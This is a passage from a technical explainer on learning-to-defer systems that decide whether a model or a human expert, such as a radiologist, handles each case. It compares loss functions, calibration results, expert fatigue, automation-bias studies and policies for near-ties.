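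Because the shrinkage depends on a, ranking cases by the gap between the outputs can also put them in the wrong order, which matters when the radiologist's time is limited. A case with a margin of 0.10 and an expert accuracy of 0.95 has a gap of 0.051. A case with a margin of 0.08 and an expert accuracy of 0.40 has a gap of 0.057. This ranking would send the radiologist the second case first, although deferring it avoids fewer errors.

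To rank cases properly or allow for a consultation cost, a hospital has to recover the expert accuracy from the deferral output:

a = s_D / (1 − s_D)

This step multiplies small errors in s_D by about (1 + a)², which is 3.24 for an expert with an accuracy of 0.80 and 4 for a perfect expert. If the radiologist's true accuracy is 0.80, the deferral output should be 0.444, but an output of 0.454 gives an estimated accuracy of about 0.83. If the model's accuracy is separately estimated at 0.82, the case would go to the radiologist by mistake.

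### The first experiments

Mozannar and Sontag tested the loss in 2020 on CIFAR-10, with simulated experts who were perfect on some classes and guessed on the others. Joint training was about one percentage point more accurate on average than training two networks separately. With only 2,000 training photographs, joint training reached 70.12% accuracy and separate training 62.33%. They attribute much of this gap to training one network instead of two. They had deliberately weakened the classifier by using a smaller network and omitting the standard step of adding altered copies of the training photographs, so the size of the gain may not carry over to stronger models.

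They also tried an adaptation of the earlier loss from Madras and colleagues, and the system learned never to defer. As the network fitted the training photographs more closely, its training loss fell towards zero while the expert's loss stayed the same, so the model looked better than the expert on every training photograph. A hospital that estimates a model's accuracy from the images it was trained on can make the same mistake.

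Mozannar and Sontag tested their method with real human answers from CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty for each CIFAR-10 test photograph. They used half of these photographs to learn where people make mistakes, then predicted the mistakes people would make on the 50,000 training photographs. Joint training reached 96.29% accuracy, against 95.09% for separate training, but it deferred 48% of photographs instead of 21%, or about 23 extra deferrals for each error avoided.

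The loss can be adjusted by putting a weight α on the first term for images that the expert gets right. At α = 0, the network does not have to learn the labels of those images. In simulations with two groups of cases and a model too simple to fit both, this version was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than separate training, while the standard version, α = 1, did no better than separate training. But only α = 1 guarantees the optimal rule in the limit, as Verma and Nalisnick (2022) point out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, so the gain from specialising in this experiment came without that guarantee.

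### One-vs-all outputs

Verma and Nalisnick noticed that the recovered expert accuracy can be greater than 1. The formula gives 1 when the deferral output is 0.5 and more than 1 when the output is larger, and a network can produce these larger outputs. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the others. The estimated accuracy was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images.

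Rounding these values down to 1 makes them valid probabilities, but it also makes the expert look perfect on those photographs. After rounding, the expected calibration error was 7.58%. This is the average gap between the expert's estimated and observed accuracy, over groups of cases with similar estimates. Using the raw deferral output as the expert's accuracy is no better. That output should be 0.5 for a perfect expert, and its calibration error was 37% in a related test with a useful expert.

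They replace the softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no predictions: whether the label is "effusion", whether it is "atelectasis", and so on, and finally whether the expert will be right. Each output lies between 0 and 1, and the outputs don't have to sum to a fixed total. The best outputs are then the probabilities themselves, so the margin does not shrink and there is no need to recover a from another quantity. In the first test, the calibration error fell to 3.01%.

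Another test used HAM10000, a set of 10,015 photographs of skin lesions. The simulated expert was a second network that also received information such as the patient's age and was right 74% of the time. The one-vs-all method predicted this expert's error rate much more accurately than the softmax method did. Its overall accuracy was similar to or better than that of the other methods on skin lesions, galaxy photographs and offensive tweets.

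A calibration error of 3% is still larger than many margins. It may also understate the error on individual cases, because overestimates and underestimates within a group cancel. The separate outputs also have the drawback that the label probabilities need not add up to 1, even though exactly one label is right.

### Adding a consultation cost after training

*Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) showed that including a fixed consultation cost c in the softmax loss can stop the classifier from learning properly. The cost adds a small reward for every wrong label, as if each might be right. Suppose the right label is certain, the expert is always wrong and c = 0.1. The best outputs are then as follows.

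| Number of labels | Output for the right label | Output for each wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.009 |

The right label still has the largest output, so a perfectly trained network would choose it. But with 100 labels, its lead is only 0.09, and a network trained on limited data can easily mix up two labels. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, even accuracy on the training photographs fell as the cost rose. The version Mozannar and Sontag originally used has this problem only on images the expert gets wrong. The one-vs-all loss develops a similar problem when extended to include a fixed cost.

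Narasimhan and colleagues therefore train without the consultation cost, c, and add it afterwards. One of their methods estimates the label probabilities and the expert's chance of error, then defers when the model's estimated chance of error is at least the expert's plus c. A hospital can then change c without retraining. Their other method freezes the classifier and trains only the deferral output, using the chosen value of c.

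In tests on photographs, with experts trained on only some of the classes, such as dogs, both methods were more accurate than the softmax and one-vs-all losses at most deferral rates, especially when the system deferred few photographs. In a simulation where a linear model could not represent the true probabilities, the method that relies on those probabilities did worse than training the deferral output. Adding the cost afterwards cannot correct a poor estimate of p(x).

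### The asymmetric softmax

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) prove in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that the impossible accuracies arise with any loss of this form that treats deferral exactly like another label, whether or not it uses a softmax. The label probabilities have to add up to 1, but the expert's accuracy can be anything from 0 to 1, whatever those probabilities are.

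Their asymmetric softmax calculates the label probabilities from the label scores alone. For the expert's accuracy, it leaves the score of the most likely label out of the total. If the label weights add up to 1, the largest is p and the deferral weight is w, the estimated accuracy is

w / (w + 1 − p)

This is always between 0 and 1, and it equals p exactly when w = p. Choosing the option with the largest weight therefore still gives the optimal rule when the estimates are right. The table shows two of the tests. The first used CIFAR-100 and a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on 60 of the 100 classes and guessed on the rest. The second used ImageNet-16H, with real human answers.

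| Test | Loss | System error | Model keeps | Calibration error for the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Original softmax | 24.05% | 60.25% | 18.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | One-vs-all | 22.81% | 79.76% | 6.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | Asymmetric softmax | 22.48% | 92.63% | 5.58% |
| ImageNet-16H | Original softmax | 15.08% | 26.41% | 22.92% |
| ImageNet-16H | One-vs-all | 14.17% | 21.56% | 11.57% |
| ImageNet-16H | Asymmetric softmax | 12.59% | 39.48% | 8.13% |

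On CIFAR-100, the asymmetric softmax and the one-vs-all loss had almost the same error rate, but the asymmetric softmax deferred 7% of photographs and the one-vs-all loss deferred 20%. When the simulated expert was right 94% of the time on the 60 classes, the original softmax had an error rate of 18.7% and deferred 60% of photographs, while the asymmetric softmax had an error rate of 19.3% and deferred 15%. With real human answers, even the best method's estimates of expert accuracy were off by 8 percentage points on average.

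Cao and colleagues also prove that a low surrogate loss guarantees a good classifier as well as a good system. This partly answers the objection that, when no experts are available, a jointly trained model may do badly on the cases it usually defers. But the classifier can be good on all cases only if it has enough capacity, and a classifier with that much capacity has little to gain from specialising.

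### What changes with several experts

With several experts, the original softmax shrinks the margin even more. Montreuil and colleagues show that its best outputs are the true probabilities divided by 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. With eight experts who are each right 80% of the time, the divisor is 7.4, and a margin of 0.02 becomes 0.0027. With 32 such experts, it becomes less than 0.001. Adding an exact copy of an existing expert shrinks the margin further without changing which option is best.

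Training also becomes less even, because each expert who is right about an image adds a term to the loss, so images that many experts get right have the largest effect on the network. A newer loss called PiCCE avoids this by counting only the correct expert with the highest score. But each update then lowers the scores of the other correct experts, so an expert whose score starts slightly lower can stay lower. In a simulation with a rare specialist, the model trained with PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases that other experts also got right, while the model trained with Montreuil and colleagues' loss did so 99% of the time. With the asymmetric softmax, errors in predicting the experts also change the label scores, and this effect can grow with the number of experts.

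Montreuil and colleagues propose a "decoupled" loss, with an ordinary softmax for the labels and a separate yes-or-no output for each expert. The outputs that minimize the expected loss are exactly the label probabilities and the experts' accuracies. With a single expert, equal weights and no consultation cost, the decoupled loss is the same as a hybrid loss that Narasimhan and colleagues had used to get the estimates for their first method. Montreuil and colleagues also show why separating the outputs matters more as the number of experts grows. The table gives system accuracy on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts who largely duplicated one another.

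| Loss | 8 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 91.8% | 91.9% |
| One-vs-all | 90.1% | 88.0% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 78.3% |
| Original softmax | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| Classifier alone, no deferral | 91.0% | 90.8% |

Only the decoupled loss did better than not deferring. But these experts were designed to expose the problem, and the differences were much smaller with real people. With 20 human answers per photograph from CIFAR-10H, the decoupled loss reached 96.2%, while the other losses in the table reached 95.3% to 96.0%.

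If the labels and the experts have separate networks, the decoupled loss splits into two parts that do not affect each other, so training the networks one after the other has the same best solution as training them together. In a test on photographs of clothing, the results of the two approaches differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Sharing one network for both tasks added about 0.4 points, presumably because features that help with one task also help with the other.

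However, the part of the loss that trains the classifier doesn't depend on the experts' answers, so it doesn't train a small model to specialise. In the example with two patterns, it would favour pattern A and lose the 50 extra right answers. The decoupled loss is therefore most attractive when the model is large enough to label most images well.

### Comparing a fixed model with an expert

For models that are too expensive to retrain, Soen and colleagues imagine reweighting the data so that the model does well on it. Under 0-1 loss, a case the model gets right keeps a weight of 1, and a case it gets wrong has a lower weight, which is 0.135 at a temperature setting of 0.5. They reweight the data for the expert in the same way. A small network learns to tell the two reweighted datasets apart, and the system defers cases that look more typical of the expert's dataset. The ratio of the two densities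 at x shows whether the model or the expert does better there, and it gives the "density-ratio" losses their name.

The network needs the expert's answers only during training, so the system can decide whether to defer a new case without consulting the expert first. But if the model is right with probability 0.82 and the expert with probability 0.80, the weights average 0.844 and 0.827, and the network's best output is about 0.505. With no consultation cost, the threshold is 0.5, so the 0.02 margin between the model and the expert shrinks to a margin of only 0.005 between the output and the threshold.

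In the previous section's experiments, the density-ratio method, trained with smoother losses, was the best or second best on data with noisy labels, rare classes or specialist experts. Its closest competitor, the learned rule that failed on images of tissue, outperformed it in two other settings.

Soen and colleagues prove that their method can reach the optimal rule under 0-1 loss, but only for one consultation cost and one threshold at a time. A hospital that changed the threshold to match its staffing would lose this guarantee. In the experiments, the method still worked well when the researchers changed the threshold to get different deferral rates.

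### What consistency guarantees

A surrogate loss is Bayes-consistent if fully minimizing it also reduces regret to zero. The original softmax, one-vs-all, asymmetric and decoupled losses all have this property. But with 32 simulated experts on CIFAR-10, systems trained with these losses ranged in accuracy from 71.2% to 91.9%.

The guarantee assumes that the network can represent any function, as *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) emphasises. The paper develops losses for several experts that have realizable consistency, meaning that if some model of the chosen type can form an error-free system with the experts, minimising the loss finds such a system. The original softmax and one-vs-all losses lack this property. Realizable consistency helps when a small model could correctly handle exactly the cases the experts get wrong, but it doesn't apply when the model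 is right with probability 0.82 and the expert with probability 0.80, because either choice will sometimes be wrong.

Training also has to find the lowest loss. The simplest loss in Mao and colleagues' family has both properties, at least with two or more experts. But when Montreuil and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, the classifier was right only about 10% of the time, which is chance level for ten classes. With this loss, updates become very small when the network gives no correct option much weight, so a network that starts badly may never recover.

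Using a surrogate can also require more data. Charusaie and colleagues calculate that if a developer could minimise the error count directly, the number of cases needed to guarantee a regret of at most ε would grow roughly as 1/ε². For the softmax surrogate, the number in their guarantee grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, so halving the guaranteed regret takes about 16 times as many cases rather than four times as many.

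Near the switching point, the surrogate loss barely changes even when the decision changes. Take a yes-or-no question with p = 0.82 and a = 0.80, and suppose a network trained with the decoupled loss estimates both at 0.81. The tied estimates give no basis for choosing between predicting and deferring, yet the average loss on such cases is just 0.00065 above the minimum of about 0.97. With p = 0.60 and a = 0.80, estimating both at 0.70 would raise the loss by 0.048, about 74 times as much. Training therefore corrects large estimation errors much more strongly than small ones.

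Even unlimited data and capacity would not guarantee the right decision on every near-tie, because consistency only guarantees that regret approaches zero, and wrong decisions on near-ties add very little regret. As training continued, the range of margins with wrong decisions could shrink towards zero, along with the regret, but at every stage the system could still be wrong on every case within that range.

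## What happens when the expert's accuracy changes?

A hospital estimates its radiologist's accuracy from past readings. If the radiologist is less accurate at the end of a shift than at the start, even a precise estimate of their average accuracy will be wrong for much of the day.

### The rule with time in it

Let a_t(x) be the probability that the expert is right on cases like x at time t, where t may be the hour or the number of cases read so far. Mou and colleagues compare the two chances of error at each moment, as before, and get the rule "defer when

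a_t(x) ≥ p(x)".

The top-class probability has no time index because the link between images and diagnoses is assumed to stay the same. If the system also has a record of which recent readings were right, a_t(x) is the expert's chance of being right given that record.

Suppose the model's accuracy on a group of images is 0.80, and the radiologist's accuracy on them falls linearly from 0.85 to 0.72 over an eight-hour shift that starts at 8:00. After t hours the radiologist's accuracy is 0.85 − 0.01625t, which reaches 0.80 after 3.08 hours. The optimal rule therefore defers these images to the radiologist until about 11:05 and uses the model's predictions after that.

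| Who reads the images | Errors per 1,000 images |
|---|---|
| Radiologist all day | 215 |
| Model all day | 200 |
| Radiologist until 11:05, then the model | about 190 |

A hospital that knew only the radiologist's average accuracy, 0.785, would give the model every image and make about ten more errors than necessary. A hospital that had measured the radiologist's accuracy only in the early morning would defer every image and make about 25 more than necessary. The exact time of the switch matters much less. Misestimating either accuracy by 0.01 moves the switch by 37 minutes but adds only about 0.4 errors per 1,000 images, because the model and the radiologist are almost equally accurate on the images in between. With a consultation cost of 0.02, the switch comes at about 9:51.

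If the radiologist's accuracy falls in the same way on all images, only images with a top-class probability between 0.72 and 0.85 move from the radiologist to the model during the day. If the radiologist is always better than the model, or always worse, knowing the time of day doesn't improve the decision, unless the radiologist has limited time. In that case, the radiologist's readings are most valuable early in the shift.

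### How much radiologists' accuracy varies

As evidence of large changes in accuracy, Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which specificity on mammograms fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The figures are correct, but they don't show that the radiologists were getting tired. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Reading Mammograms?* (2020), the radiologists read a set of 60 mammograms, 20 of them abnormal, at conference workshops. Specificity returned to 81.39% in the mid-afternoon and fell again to 73.95% in the late afternoon. The researchers ruled out fatigue because the sessions did not resemble a working day. The conference version of the study, *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020), counts 197 reading assessments, so each radiologist probably read the set once and the study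 compares different people at different hours.

The time of day had no significant effect on how often the radiologists found the lesions. Sensitivity rose slightly in the late morning, and the researchers suggest that radiologists were then more willing to call an image suspicious. Such a change lowers accuracy under 0-1 loss, but it may not raise the expected loss if a missed cancer is counted as much worse than a false alarm.

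Studies of routine work disagree about how accuracy changes during the day. *Time of day and mammographic reader performance* found that in a population screening programme, sensitivity fell and specificity rose as the day went on, though the differences were small. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* (2022) reports instead that the odds of calling a woman back for more tests rose with every hour. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* found no significant difference by time of day.

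Long shifts and night work seem to have a clearer effect. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes 8,062 images read by ten residents who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Major discrepancies between their reports and the final ones rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours. In an analysis of 2.9 million examinations, major discrepancies were more common late in shifts and when workloads were high. The AuntMinnie article *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* reports error rates of 2% by day and 3% at night for 32 radiology fellows.

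If the expert's error rate rises from 1% to 2%, the number of errors doubles, but accuracy falls by only one percentage point. If accuracy fell by one point on every case, the deferral decision would change only for cases with margins of 0.01 or less. But these rates are averages over many easy images, and accuracy may fall further on the difficult ones that a system is likely to defer.

### Learning the pattern

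Mou and colleagues built two systems that track changes in an expert's accuracy. One has a separate deferral output for each position in a sequence of cases, such as the first or the thirtieth image. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries memory from one case to the next, and it also receives the result of the expert's last checked answer. They compared both with an ordinary system trained on the same cases without information about their order.

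For the first test, the researchers searched CIFAR-10H for people whose accuracy changed as they worked. Each of the 2,571 annotators had labelled 200 photographs in a row. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first half and the second for 18 of them, and the researchers chose three of these. They smoothed each person's accuracy into a curve with 50 steps and simulated an expert whose accuracy followed that curve, regardless of how difficult each photograph was.

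| Annotator | Change during the session | System that ignores time | Separate outputs | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | Nearly perfect for about 120 photographs, then a sharp fall | 90.38% | 93.83% | 93.70% |
| 1004 | A drop to about 15% accuracy midway, then recovery | 91.51% | 93.52% | 93.66% |
| 54 | Improvement, a long near-perfect period, then decline and partial recovery | 93.93% | 94.86% | 94.84% |

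The gains range from 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points. Both new systems deferred fewer photographs when the expert was less accurate.

The researchers then replaced the simulated answers with each annotator's 200 real ones. The recurrent network gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over the system that ignored time, although the last gain could not be distinguished from zero. The same answers had produced the curves, so the network had already learned when each annotator would make mistakes. The replay shows that the gains persist when some photographs are harder than others, but not that the annotators would make mistakes at the same points in another session.

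For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues had no record of one radiologist's accuracy over time, so they used a pattern from Vosshenrich and colleagues' study of 117,402 reports by residents. That study measured how similar each draft was to the final report. Similarity fell over each working day, with a partial recovery around midday. When Mou and colleagues scaled this pattern to the accuracy of real CheXpert radiologists, between about 70% and 89%, the drift was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they amplified it until the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%.

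With the amplified drift, the average AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.837 with separate outputs and to 0.836 with the recurrent network. AUROC is the chance that an image with a given finding gets a higher score than one without it. For a second pattern, from an emergency department, it rose from 0.774 to 0.807 and 0.806, respectively. Mou and colleagues call this a stress test rather than an estimate of how real radiologists perform. At the more realistic scale they tried first, a hospital would have gained little by taking the time of day into account.

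A third test, on abusive tweets, used three invented curves for the expert's accuracy: a steady decline, a warm-up followed by fatigue, and an improvement with practice. The recurrent network gained between 0.88 and 1.35 points.

Most of the recurrent network's gain on the photographs came from the learned pattern, since withholding all feedback about the expert reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert's accuracy changed unexpectedly, adding between 0.20 and 0.58 points during a sudden 15-point drop that lasted five steps.

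Learning how an expert's accuracy changes over time can also hurt performance if the pattern later changes. In one test, the sequences ran ten steps longer than in training, and simulated annotator 54 was ten points less accurate in those steps than at the end of the learned curve. The recurrent network did 1.58 points worse than the system that ignored time. The system with separate outputs kept using its last output and stayed ahead in every test of this kind.

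### Feedback only on deferred cases

A system gets evidence of the expert's accuracy only from the cases it defers. Suppose the system in the shift example estimates the radiologist's accuracy from recent readings alone and stops deferring at 11:05. The radiologist returns from lunch with an accuracy of 0.85, but the system has no new readings with which to update its late-morning estimate. It therefore keeps every image and makes five more errors per 100 images than it would by deferring.

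A system that overestimates the radiologist tends to correct its mistake, because it keeps deferring and so collects data on the radiologist's errors. Lasting mistakes are therefore more likely to be underestimates of the expert, which favour the model. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback.

Suppose that, for these checks, the hospital sends the radiologist 2% of the images that the model would otherwise keep. If the radiologist's accuracy is still 0.72, compared with the model's 0.80, the checks add 0.02 × 0.08 = 0.0016 errors per image, or 1.6 per 1,000. Once the radiologist is back at 0.85, the hospital needs about 200 checked readings to be confident that the radiologist is more accurate than the model. With 100 images a day, the hospital would make two checks a day and need 100 days. Occasional checks can therefore reveal a lasting change, such as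 the effect of new training, but not a recovery during a lunch break. To follow changes within a day, the hospital has to combine data from many days and learn the usual pattern.

In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Duy, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) add exploration to a system that learns while in use. The system usually takes the action with the highest score, but with a small probability it picks at random from all the labels and all the experts available at that moment. Duy and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the average regret per case, measured against the best fixed rule of the same simple type, shrinks towards zero. Experts can also come and go, because the scores of absent experts don't affect training.

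A hospital could hardly use this kind of exploration unchanged, because with ten labels and two experts, five out of six random choices would be random diagnoses. The system would have to explore only by deferring more often. Duy and colleagues also assume that the system learns whether its own answers were right, but a hospital may never find this out for an image that no radiologist has read.

Saketos and colleagues drop that assumption. Their system learns the right answer to a query only if it defers the query, and only after an expert has worked through the queue. It has to use these answers to estimate how accurate the model is at each level of confidence. Suppose the model is right on 60% of queries at one level, which is low enough that the system should defer them. The model still has a 22% chance of being right on all of the first three queries reviewed at that level. A system that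 took its accuracy estimate from those three alone would stop deferring at that level and receive no more answers that could correct the estimate.

Their method avoids this problem by using a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy. In a run of 50,000 queries, three right answers out of three give an estimate of only 1%, while 100 out of 100 give 88%. The system therefore defers often at first and less often as evidence accumulates, though a long queue delays that evidence. The method would also not detect a tired expert's mistakes, because it treats every expert answer as correct.

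*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) separates asking an expert from adopting the answer, and its system learns to correct what the expert says. So a hospital could check whether a radiologist's accuracy has recovered without having to use the reading, though the check would still take the radiologist's time.

### When each deferral tires the expert

So far, we have assumed that the radiologist's accuracy depends on the time of day. If it instead depends on how many images the radiologist has read, each deferral affects later ones, so comparing the two probabilities case by case is no longer optimal.

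Suppose a radiologist is right with probability 0.95 on the first image they read and 0.75 on the second, whichever images those are. Image 1 arrives before image 2, and the model is right with probability 0.90 on image 1 and 0.60 on image 2. The case-by-case rule defers both, because 0.95 is greater than 0.90 and 0.75 is greater than 0.60, and gets 0.95 + 0.75 = 1.70 right answers on average. If the model predicts on image 1 and defers only image 2, the radiologist reads image 2 first, and the average rises to 0.90 + 0.95 = 1.85. Deferring image 1 gains 0.05 on that image but loses 0.20 on image 2, so the future loss works like a consultation cost.

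Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model an expert whose accuracy changes with workload. In their simulation, accuracy rises during a warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve as the number of deferred cases grows. In one example, it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. Cases that the model answers cause no fatigue. The system tracks how many cases the expert has read and uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find a rule with high accuracy over the whole session while keeping the expert's share of cases within set limits.

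On four image datasets, the method was more accurate than earlier ones at the same coverage, and it also worked with simulated experts whose fatigue curves it had not seen in training. But the earlier methods assume that the expert's accuracy stays constant, and the test was designed around experts who tire. The simulated experts also never recover during a session. A radiologist might recover while the model handles a run of easy images, and the best rule would then have to schedule those rests too.

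### Experts not seen in training

A hospital also has to estimate accuracy from scratch when a new radiologist arrives. Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, do this with a short test. For each label, they count how many cases the new expert has seen, n, and how many the expert got right, t. If every accuracy is equally plausible beforehand, the estimate is

(t + 1) / (n + 2)

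An expert who gets four effusions out of four right has an estimated accuracy of 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.14. After 40 out of 40, the estimate is 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The deferral network receives these estimates and their uncertainty along with the model's outputs, but not the expert's identity, so it can learn a comparison that also applies to new experts. A hospital that knows a new expert is a chest specialist can start from a higher estimate.

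An earlier method, L2D-Pop, instead trains a network to summarise an expert's behaviour from a few answers. Strong and colleagues found that it adapts poorly to experts unlike those in its training data. On four medical imaging datasets, their method improved performance with such experts by up to a relative 28%.

With four answers per label, the short test can settle only the clearest cases, because a standard deviation of 0.14 is larger than most of the margins in the examples above. Using one figure per label also still mixes easy cases with hard ones.

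### Does the handoff change the expert?

Developers usually estimate a(x) from readings that experts made on their own. The estimate is right only if experts decide the same way when a system hands them a case.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with 198 people recruited online. Each judged whether an animal was present in 80 photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. A deferral system had handed all 80 to a human, and the researchers had chosen them so that the model's prediction was right for exactly half. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both.

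Participants were right on 58.4% of the photographs when they saw no message and on 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. The researchers suspect that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult photograph. Seeing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over photographs with and without the deferral message. The harm came from wrong predictions. On photographs that the model got wrong, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, against 50.6% under the other conditions.

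A 3.5-point difference in accuracy can change whether a model should defer. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right on photographs like these should defer to people if they would be told of the deferral, and answer itself if they wouldn't.

The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) describes another favourable result, from a 2023 experiment by Hemmer and colleagues. People performed better and were more satisfied with the task when an AI delegated cases to them, whether or not they knew it was doing so.

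A later study with clinicians was less encouraging. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to make treatment decisions for written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of these. The clinicians first decided three cases without AI. In six more cases, 125 of them saw all the model's predictions. For the other 134, the system replaced the wrong predictions and a few right ones with a message that the model "defers to you".

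The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold the prediction.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Conditions left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatments but not the increase in untreated conditions. The drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in untreated conditions from 31% to 42% was. If an untreated condition does more harm than an unnecessary treatment, the handoff did more harm than the drop in accuracy indicates.

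The clinicians may have taken "defers to you" as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. They could also see the model's predictions for the other conditions, which may have drawn their attention away from the one it deferred on. This distraction could not occur in the Serengeti study, where each photograph had only one question. The order of the cases may also have mattered, because the cases without AI always came first.

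Experience with decision support tools may reduce the problem. The share of untreated conditions was 13 percentage points higher with AI than without it among clinicians who had never used such a tool, and 2 points higher among those who had. The study was too small to test this difference reliably, and the experienced group also included more physicians. If the difference is real, a hospital's estimate of a(x) from the first weeks of a new system would soon be out of date, even if fatigue didn't affect its radiologists.

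## What should a system do when model and expert are nearly tied?

A hospital may know that its model and its radiologist are about equally accurate on some images without knowing which is better. If the margin between them is 0.01, finding out takes about 6,150 checked readings, and the radiologist's accuracy may change while the hospital collects them. The hospital therefore needs a policy for near-ties that works even if the hospital is wrong about which is better.

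### A default within a band

The simplest policy is a default. The hospital chooses a half-width w and gives every case with a margin between −w and w to the same decision-maker. Each case that the default assigns wrongly adds the size of its margin to the expected number of errors, so

regret ≤ w · P(|d(x)| ≤ w)

The 10,000 cases have margins spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, so the band contains 1,000 of them when w = 0.02. The bound then allows 20 extra errors. The actual number is five, the same as for the constant bias of 0.02 in the earlier example.

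| Policy in the band | Cases deferred | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the true margin | 5,000 | 0 |
| Always the model | 4,500 | 5 |
| Always the radiologist | 5,500 | 5 |

The two defaults produce the same number of errors, but defaulting to the radiologist takes 1,000 more readings. A hospital short of radiologists would choose the model, while one that wants a person to be responsible for doubtful cases would choose the radiologist. Choosing the radiologist would also give the hospital more data on the radiologist's accuracy.

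The choice of default matters more when margins cluster. In the hospital where 3,000 cases share a margin of −0.02, a band with w = 0.03 covers all of them. Defaulting to the radiologist then adds 60 errors, while defaulting to the model adds none.

A default only moves the cutoff from zero to one edge of the band, and the decision still flips there. Favouring the model within the band is the same as adding w to the consultation cost, and favouring the radiologist is the same as subtracting w.

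A real system also has to define the band by estimated margins. If these estimates are off by up to ε, a case in the band can have a true margin as large as w + ε, so assigning it wrongly can raise the expected loss by up to that amount. If w is at least ε, every case outside the band goes to whichever of the model and the expert is better on it. The band should therefore be about as wide as the estimation error.

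### Delayed switching

Suppose the hospital checks 400 new readings of one kind of image every week. The radiologist's true accuracy is 0.80, and the hospital knows that the model's is 0.82. In about one week in six, the radiologist's estimated accuracy reaches 0.82 by chance. A system that follows the latest estimate would switch who reads these images about 14 times a year, even though neither reader's true accuracy has changed.

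The hospital can instead keep the current reader until the estimated margin is clearly past the switching point, for example by 0.03. This is called hysteresis, and a thermostat uses it when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that the boiler doesn't start and stop every minute. The images then move to the radiologist only when the estimate reaches 0.85, which happens by chance about once every three years, and they usually move back within a few weeks. Extra errors fall from an average of about 3.3 per 1,000 images to about 0.4.

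If the radiologist's true accuracy rises to 0.84, the system takes about three weeks to switch, and in the meantime it makes 20 more errors per 1,000 images than necessary. With very precise estimates it would never switch, because a margin of 0.02 is inside the band. The loss per image is still at most w while the true margin stays within the band, and a hospital with more precise estimates can use a narrower band. The weekly checks also take up the radiologist's time, because they have to continue while the model reads the images.

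This method works only when something recurs, such as a kind of image or a patient who returns for more scans, so it cannot help two new patients whose margins are −0.001 and 0.001. Waiting can also be harmful when a system acts in several steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that handing over a task helps most before the system has done something irreversible, and that the benefit may shrink as side effects accumulate.

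### Prediction sets for the deferral rule

A system can also report that it doesn't know whether to defer. It can do this with conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into sets of plausible answers. Suppose a hospital wants sets that contain the right label for 90% of images. It takes 1,000 labeled images that the model did not train on and records the confidence the model gave to each image's right label. If that confidence was at least 0.15 for 90% of the images, the hospital lists every label with a confidence of at least 0.15 for each new image. With a small correction for sample size, this method reaches the 90% target even if the model is badly calibrated, provided that the new images come from the same population as the old ones.

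*Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) applies conformal prediction to the deferral rule. The possible outputs are "answer" and "defer", and a set containing both means the system cannot tell which is better. The method can also produce an interval for the expert's accuracy. If the model's chance of being right is 0.82 and the interval runs from 0.74 to 0.86, either could be better. If the interval runs from 0.85 to 0.93, the system should defer.

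An earlier workshop version by Fang and Nalisnick builds on the one-vs-all loss and describes two uses for the sets. The system can abstain from deciding an unclear case, or it can make a consensus prediction using both the model and the expert. The workshop version found improvements over ordinary deferral on CIFAR-10. The 2026 paper tests other tasks too, including hate speech, and finds that using the deferral rule's uncertainty makes decisions safer. But someone still has to decide the cases on which the system abstains, and a consensus takes an expert's time even when the model would have been right alone. A hospital would have to count this extra work before comparing the method with a simple default.

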